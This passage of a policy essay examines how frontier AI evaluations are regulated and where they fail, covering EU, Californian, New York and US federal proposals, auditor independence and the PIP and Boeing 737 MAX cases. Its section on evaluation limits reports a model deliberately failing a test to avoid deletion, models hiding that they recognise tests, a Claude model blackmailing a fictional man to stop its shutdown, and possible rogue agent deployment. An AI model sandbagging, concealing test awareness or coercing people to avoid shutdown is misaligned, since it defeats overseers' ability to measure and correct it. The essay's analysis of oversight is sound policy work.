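Commission evaluations are likely to be rare. Routine testing falls under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

That chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, but it allows two exceptions. A company doesn't need outsiders if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. It can also go without them if it searched early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and found nobody qualified. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk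 is acceptable.

The shortage of evaluators makes the second exception reasonable, but a developer could create that shortage by offering only four days of access and demanding strict control over publication. Regulators would need to check the terms of the call as well as how long it stayed open. The first exception is weak because the company itself makes the initial comparison between the two models.

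### California and New York

California's main law on frontier AI, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September 2026. One, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing covered audits after that. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing.

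Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the rules on auditor independence. An auditor can't accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it can't review its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so someone could check an old audit after an accident.

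The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations". Neither law requires a frontier developer to get an audit, though an audit can reduce its legal liability. A separate California law, however, requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes.

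The register may also miss much of the most important work. A "covered" audit checks internal controls or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might not qualify. Narrow definitions have caused trouble before. The Center for Democracy and Technology thinks New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

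Newsom signed an executive order nine days after the two laws. It moved some deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's rules. One idea under consideration is to place approved verifiers inside frontier companies.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly covers safety frameworks and incident reports, and it lets developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator.

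### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result.

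The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the safety framework was good enough, which a compliance audit can't do because a company could fully comply with a weak framework.

The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This timetable is fast enough to be useful, but the 14-day reply is about fixes, and the bill has no separate procedure for a developer that thinks the verifier got its facts wrong.

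Under the bill, if federal or participating state officials thought the developer had redacted too much of the report, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could read the full version in private and rule within 30 days. Neither the verifier nor the public could ask for a ruling.

If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it for up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within another 30. At the hearing, the government would have to show all the information it relied on and prove that its evidence was adequate. The Secretary could then issue a renewable 90-day order, which the developer could challenge in a federal court in Washington.

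These are serious defence rights, but they have one large gap. The Secretary who issued the first order would also decide the hearing, and ordinary court review would have to wait for the longer order, so the government would be judging its own decision for up to 45 days. This may be acceptable when a mistake could kill many people, but only if officials use the power honestly.

### Anthropic's draft

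In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before blocking a model.

The judge would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*).

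Developers would hire and pay their own evaluators, with fees that didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves. They would have to report an imminent danger to the department within 72 hours, but the department could never set standards for their work.

According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought its rules on auditors' access to information were better. He also saw some sense in limiting emergency powers if one didn't trust the president to use them responsibly. That argument supports involving judges early, but not letting evaluators certify themselves.

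Both bills would override many state rules. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's bill would displace state laws on third-party audits. An audit by a self-certified evaluator would then replace Illinois's compulsory audit. After criticism, Anthropic admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

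### The measures compared

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who picks the evaluator | What independence means | What the public sees | How a developer can contest a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with evaluation powers since August | The Commission | Independence of every AI provider; recent contracts count | No duty to publish the evaluation | Written reply before a fine, then the Court of Justice |
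| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September; register due by 2029 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No interest likely to impair objectivity; no review of the auditor's own work | Details of registered auditors | It can decline the audit or change auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, if it wants an evaluation | No test for evaluators | The developer's safety framework | In court, if the state seeks a penalty |
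| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the House | The developer, from a licensed list if it is among the largest | Verifiers independent of the AI industry; no financial interest between auditor and developer | Redacted reports within 30 days | A reply on fixes; a hearing and court review for emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Unrevised text leaked in October | The developer | Self-certified; fees can't depend on results | Transparency reports on new models | Before a judge, who must approve any block |

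The bottom two rows may change soon. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws, but a week later Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the text had not been released. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain, with a Republican still in the White House.

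Some members of Congress would rather have the government do the testing. A bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but an intelligence agency might tell the public little about what it finds.

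### Should verifiers compete for developers' business?

The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers come from what the law scholar Gillian Hadfield calls "regulatory markets". The government sets the level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers meet it. Developers must hire one of these verifiers, which compete for their business. AI Frontiers gives the main arguments for this approach: officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, detailed rules go out of date quickly, private verifiers work closer to the technology, and competition gives them a reason to improve their methods.

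Connecticut is trying a version of this under a spring 2026 law that lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot. Their certificates will help a company in court but won't fully protect it from lawsuits.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect a market to draw engineers and auditors from AI companies into independent work. They think METR, Apollo Research, security firms and large audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers. The article doesn't discuss what happens if developers prefer lenient verifiers.

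That is the main fear about this model. Bullock warned that auditors under Anthropic's draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

A developer that chooses its own verifier could gain an unfair advantage even if every verifier is honest. Suppose five honest verifiers each have a 30% chance of passing a developer that should fail, and their errors are unrelated. If the developer hires one at random, it passes 30% of the time. If it can consult all five first and hire any that seems satisfied, it passes 83% of the time.

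Supporters reply that a licence changes the incentives, because a verifier that loses it loses all its customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model the verifier had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a reason to report unwelcome findings. The government could also order a new assessment at any time to check earlier findings, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements.

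The reply is good, but it works only if somebody discovers the leniency. If a lenient verifier had a 2% chance of exposure each year, it would have an 82% chance of going ten years without being exposed. The threat is also vague, because the bill defines acceptable protection as protection that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and a verifier could argue about that for a long time. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except when their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. This could attract more verifiers, but a careless one would have little to lose except its licence.

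The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if there were few other verifiers. Accounting had this problem after Arthur Andersen collapsed, leaving four big firms. In 2005 prosecutors could have charged one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, but they settled instead, partly because they feared losing another big firm.

An easier fix would be to discourage developers from dropping strict verifiers. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. The departing auditor says publicly whether it agrees with the company's explanation. A similar rule for AI would have to cover verifiers that a developer consulted but didn't hire, or it would miss the shopping around in the example above. Other proposals take the choice of verifier away from the developer, or rely on insurers, whose own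 money would be at stake.

### Inspecting the auditors

Customers can't easily judge evaluators. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says that outsiders have no way of knowing whether a company is equipped for the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN adds that people will always doubt the impartiality of a "pay-for-play business", so someone has to supervise the auditors.

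American financial auditors have had such a supervisor since the Enron scandal. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It is funded mostly by fees on listed companies, so it doesn't have to win business from the audit firms it inspects. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.

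PCAOB inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, mostly those where they think mistakes are most likely or would matter most, and add others at random. The firm can't influence the choice. Inspectors read the working papers for the riskiest parts of each audit and question the people who did the work, but they don't redo the whole audit. Because the PCAOB looks for audits likely to have problems, the share of faulty audits it reports can't be taken as the rate for all audits.

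The selection needs to stay secret. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees. They used the lists to review and improve the audit files before inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over this and over cheating in staff exams.

The PCAOB publishes serious faults in particular audits without naming the clients. But under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, it publishes criticism of a firm's quality controls only if the firm doesn't fix the problem to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report. These controls include how the firm trains staff, checks their work and protects its independence.

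This gives a firm a strong reason to fix its faults and less reason to dispute a report that may never be made public. The firm can comment on a draft, and the PCAOB attaches the firm's response to the report, except for any confidential parts. The firm can also ask the SEC to review disputed findings. But investors may rely for a year or more on a firm whose controls the regulator has already found deficient. In October 2011 the PCAOB published criticism of Deloitte's controls from a report dated May 2008.

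A similar body for AI could choose some of an evaluator's past reports, read the model transcripts behind them and have specialists regrade a sample. It should start with evaluations where the evaluator had very little access, the result was unusually clean or the developer had just changed evaluators. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so the body could inspect all of them every year.

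A year of secrecy would be too long, though. A developer that released a model every month could bring out 12 before the public learned that its evaluator's controls were poor. A deadline of two or three months would still leave time to hire a second reviewer or tighten a conflict-of-interest rule. Faults in a particular evaluation should be published immediately, with the model's name, because people may be using that model.

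Such a body can lose political support. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and hand its work to the SEC, although the Senate dropped the plan. An inspector of AI evaluators could need even more protection because the field already faces so much distrust. The FRONTIER Act would give the job to an official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and would ask Congress's auditors at the GAO to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent of the industry.

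## Can an independent evaluation still give false assurance?

An evaluator can be well chosen, properly supervised and free to publish, and still pass something dangerous. It may have asked too narrow a question, had too few people, or used methods that couldn't answer the question. Checks on medical devices and aircraft have failed in these ways, and courts and investigators later worked out why.

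### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world. EU law required it to hire a "notified body", a private certifier, to examine the implants' design and the company's quality system. In 1997, PIP hired the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone not approved for use in the body. TÜV Rheinland kept certifying the company until French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

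TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited roughly once a year, but they always announced their visits. Before each one, PIP switched production to the approved gel and hid all traces of the industrial silicone, according to *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), a ruling by the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

PIP hid its purchases of industrial silicone but did not falsify its records of the approved gel. Those records showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. The auditors had checked the purchasing department. *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld a finding that the lack of purchases was an obvious anomaly. The anomaly justified a surprise visit, which would have exposed the fraud, and a call to the gel's supplier would have confirmed that something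 was wrong.

According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, TÜV Rheinland maintains that it could not have detected the fraud within the tasks the law gives certifiers. It told the French courts that auditors work by sampling. To notice the missing gel, they would have had to separate it from seven other gels by the same supplier, then compare the purchases with PIP's stocks and output. That is a fair description of the work, but it was hardly beyond a professional auditor, and PIP bought none of the gel in 2004.

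The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must do whatever is necessary to meet its obligations once it has evidence that a device may break the rules. In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof added that patients could in principle sue a certifier that failed in these duties, because the law is meant to protect patients.

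In France, TÜV Rheinland lost on the main question of fault, although the Cour de cassation sent parts of the damages back to lower courts. According to EFE, a court in Toulon ordered the company in January 2026 to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each.

Dependence played some part in this failure. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) upheld findings that auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French affiliate had played down the problems they found. The affiliate had also grown steadily closer to PIP and set the certifier's fee. But narrow scope and poor auditing probably mattered more. An auditor with no tie to PIP would also have missed the fraud if it announced every visit and never compared the gel bought with the implants made.

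The EU later required surprise audits of device makers at least once every five years. A European Commission proposal of December 2025 would limit them to "for-cause" visits, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). The PIP case shows the weakness of that rule, because there was good cause for a visit in 2004 but the auditors didn't notice it.

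RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* reports that the certifiers' association wants some of the surveillance restored. Certifiers also have a financial interest in this, since they earn money from audits. One of their representatives suggested fewer and shorter audits for companies that have passed several, and PIP might well have qualified.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

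The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' engineers do some of its certification work. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that it was pointing too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and let it act on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

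An international panel of aviation regulators found in 2019 that the FAA had known about MCAS but hadn't understood it well enough. Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about it, so nobody at the agency could easily see how the changes affected the whole aircraft. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Some employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew this but didn't tell the agency.

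Boeing's engineers had the skill to see the danger. The main fault was dependence, since the people checking Boeing's work for the FAA were Boeing employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, more than a third of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Narrow scope made this worse, because reviewers considered parts of the system separately. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve each employee who does this work and by setting penalties for managers who interfere with them.

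No outside AI evaluator is as dependent as Boeing's engineers were, so the case is more relevant to self-testing than to METR or Apollo. But any evaluator could face the same problem of fragmented testing. If one group tests a model's ability in biology, another its deceptiveness and a third its hacking, each may do good work without anyone assessing what the model could do with all three abilities at once.

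### What a clean AI result can mean

TÜV Rheinland had adequate methods for auditing a silicone factory and could have used them better, but AI evaluators don't yet have adequate methods for some of the most important questions.

According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations within the current approach can't set an upper limit on a model's abilities, reliably forecast what future models will be able to do, or robustly assess the risks from autonomous systems. Without an upper limit, a model's failure on a hacking test shows only that these testers didn't get it to succeed with the tools they used.

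Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who works on AI evaluation, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Evaluators often test one copy of a model, while a company may run thousands that can pass work to each other. Finding no problems in one copy is weak evidence that the thousands are safe together.

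A model can also behave well because it is being evaluated, roughly as PIP did when inspectors arrived. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. A hidden note said that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. In testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so evaluators can't rely on the model to disclose it.

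Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 2% of them. In 50 tests, they have a 36% chance of seeing none. If the model couldn't recognise tests, that chance would be about 0.5%.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, so the true effect is probably smaller for many models, but evaluators usually don't know how large it is. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), one of Anthropic's four conditions for outside evaluators is the skill to notice when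 an evaluation has failed, for instance because the model is faking good behaviour.

Poor methods can also make a model look worse than it is. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute criticised many studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its users or developers. It said the studies relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and often led to exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* cites an Anthropic study in which Claude threatened to reveal a fictional man's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. The researchers had repeatedly closed off the model's other options until it tried blackmail. They defend this as a way to show people what could go wrong. The result shows that the model can resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would in an ordinary office.

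Loss of control is the hardest risk to judge because there is no agreed way to measure it. An evaluator can compare a model's score on a biology test with an expert's, but there is no similar scale for how close a company is to losing control of its agents. Cotra has argued that developers' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to audit. In May, METR could say only that agents might "plausibly" have started a small rogue deployment. Another honest evaluator could have read the same evidence and called this unlikely, and readers would have had no standard for deciding between them.

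These weaknesses matter much less for findings about the company. For example, a finding that staff switched off a monitor in March depends on records and interviews, not on how a model behaves in a test.

### Six people in a large company

Even evaluators with good methods need enough people to apply them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell, the security specialist who worried about METR's reading load at Anthropic, told Global Security Mag. In security audits of large organisations, he has seen two auditors find real problems in the areas they reached, but he called the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". He welcomed the access but pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience.

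Suppose a developer has 100 projects, three of which hide a serious problem, and the evaluators have time to examine 20 chosen at random. Even if they find every problem in the projects they examine, there is a 51% chance that they will miss all three. Evaluators can do better by looking first where problems are most likely, but only if they know the company well enough to guess where that is.

John Strand, who owns another security firm, was far more enthusiastic, calling METR's access the best news he had seen all week. The two men's views don't really conflict, because six people can learn a great deal that outsiders would not have known, and their report can be valuable as long as nobody treats it as covering the whole company. Krell would call the arrangement a pilot and judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

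### Do evaluations mostly help companies look safe?

Some critics think that more evaluators would make things worse. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, argues that the whole field does harm. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evaluations reduce danger only if somebody must act on a bad result. As far as the author knows, no outside evaluation had ever blocked, delayed or constrained a model.
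2. Companies should have to prove that their work won't cause a catastrophe. Evaluators instead let them carry on until someone else proves that a particular model is dangerous.
3. Evaluators depend on companies for access, and insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise the companies publicly without losing it. When evaluators say nothing about the larger danger, outsiders take this as a sign that things are under control.
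4. The companies therefore get free testing and good publicity, paid for by charities and taxpayers, and give up almost nothing in return.

The author also thinks evaluation draws money and talented people away from campaigns for binding laws.

There is evidence for parts of this concern. UK AISI says it does not aim to call any system "safe", but companies can still mention in a launch document that it tested their model, and many readers won't know about the disclaimer. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with such staff. Leicht, who is more sympathetic to evaluations, still lists the "normalization of inaction" among the threats to them. If alarming results keep coming out and companies keep releasing models, people may get used to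 ignoring the results.

In the comments beneath the essay, one reader pointed out that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York, and that evaluators had often helped to get them passed. The same reader compared AI with medicines. American drug companies did not have to prove that their products work until 1962, after a public outcry, and the government could enforce this requirement because of earlier laws. Another reader thought that a law requiring evaluations is easier to pass when organisations that can do them already exist.

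The reply about laws is only partly convincing, because most of the laws in force let developers decide whether to hire an outside evaluator. But the essay dismisses too quickly what evaluators have revealed. Without METR, the public wouldn't know that Anthropic's August risk report had understated its acceleration, and Anthropic might not have discovered its mistake about the training pressure on Claude's reasoning. Both findings embarrassed the company, so they were poor publicity.

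METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also weaken the objection about the burden of proof. In these reviews, Anthropic has to argue that the risk is low, and METR can answer, as it did about the staff survey, that the company hasn't shown this. The objection applies much more to an evaluator that only runs tests and reports no danger.

The essay's first point is the hardest to answer, because the evaluations described so far changed documents, figures and public knowledge, but none is known to have stopped a release. Until one does, or a law lets one do so, it is fair to say that evaluation informs the public more than it restrains companies. A developer could change this without a law by announcing before a test which result would make it delay the model. If it then released the model despite that result, everyone could see that it had broken its word.

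### How a report can state its limits

Readers will misunderstand a verdict less often if the evaluator says exactly what it covers. Here is how an invented evaluation of a model's hacking ability might do this:

| Limit | What the evaluator could write |
|---|---|
| Scope | We tested whether one copy of the model could break into 40 simulated company networks. We did not test several copies working together. |
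| Access | We could read the model's reasoning but could not train it further. We relied on the developer's word that this was the version it would release. |
| Time | We asked for 20 working days and got 12, so we dropped two planned tests. |
| Confidence | We think there is an 80% chance that the model can't break into a well-defended network with the tools now available. |
| Dissent | One of our five evaluators puts this at 50%, because the model seemed to recognise 9 of the 40 tests. |
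| What would have changed our conclusion | Success on three networks, or signs that the model recognised more than 10 of the tests. |

A reader can learn much more from this than from "we found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability". She can see that the evaluators came close to their own limit for recognised tests, that the dissenter had a specific reason, and that nobody checked which model the company would release.

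Time limits will often matter. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

The evaluators should write the last row before they start and publish it with the report. Otherwise they could choose a threshold after seeing that the model met it. Stating their confidence as a number also lets other people check their record. If an evaluator is 80% confident in its conclusions about each of 50 models and is wrong about 25, readers will know to trust it less.

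The public version of an evaluation needs to include any dissent. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a classified assessment of Iraq's weapons. The State Department's analysts disagreed with its finding that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version left out many of the doubts and didn't say which agencies disagreed. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that this had misrepresented the agencies' judgement to the public. A developer that can redact a report could mislead the public in a similar way by removing one evaluator's reasons for disagreeing, so that evaluator should at least be free to say that the panel was split.

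The limits also need to appear next to the conclusion. TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system and design file, but the French courts accepted that even women outside the EU had trusted the implants because of the CE mark. Few of those women would have known what the auditors had and hadn't checked. The contract could require a company that quotes the evaluator in a launch announcement to include the one or two most important limits in the same paragraph.

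Stating an evaluation's limits doesn't excuse the evaluator from following up on a warning sign. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that its auditors only took samples, but this defence failed because the auditors had repeatedly encountered the problems. An AI evaluator might reasonably write that it did not examine the company's filters, but if it sees one fail during another test, it should investigate or at least tell readers what it saw.
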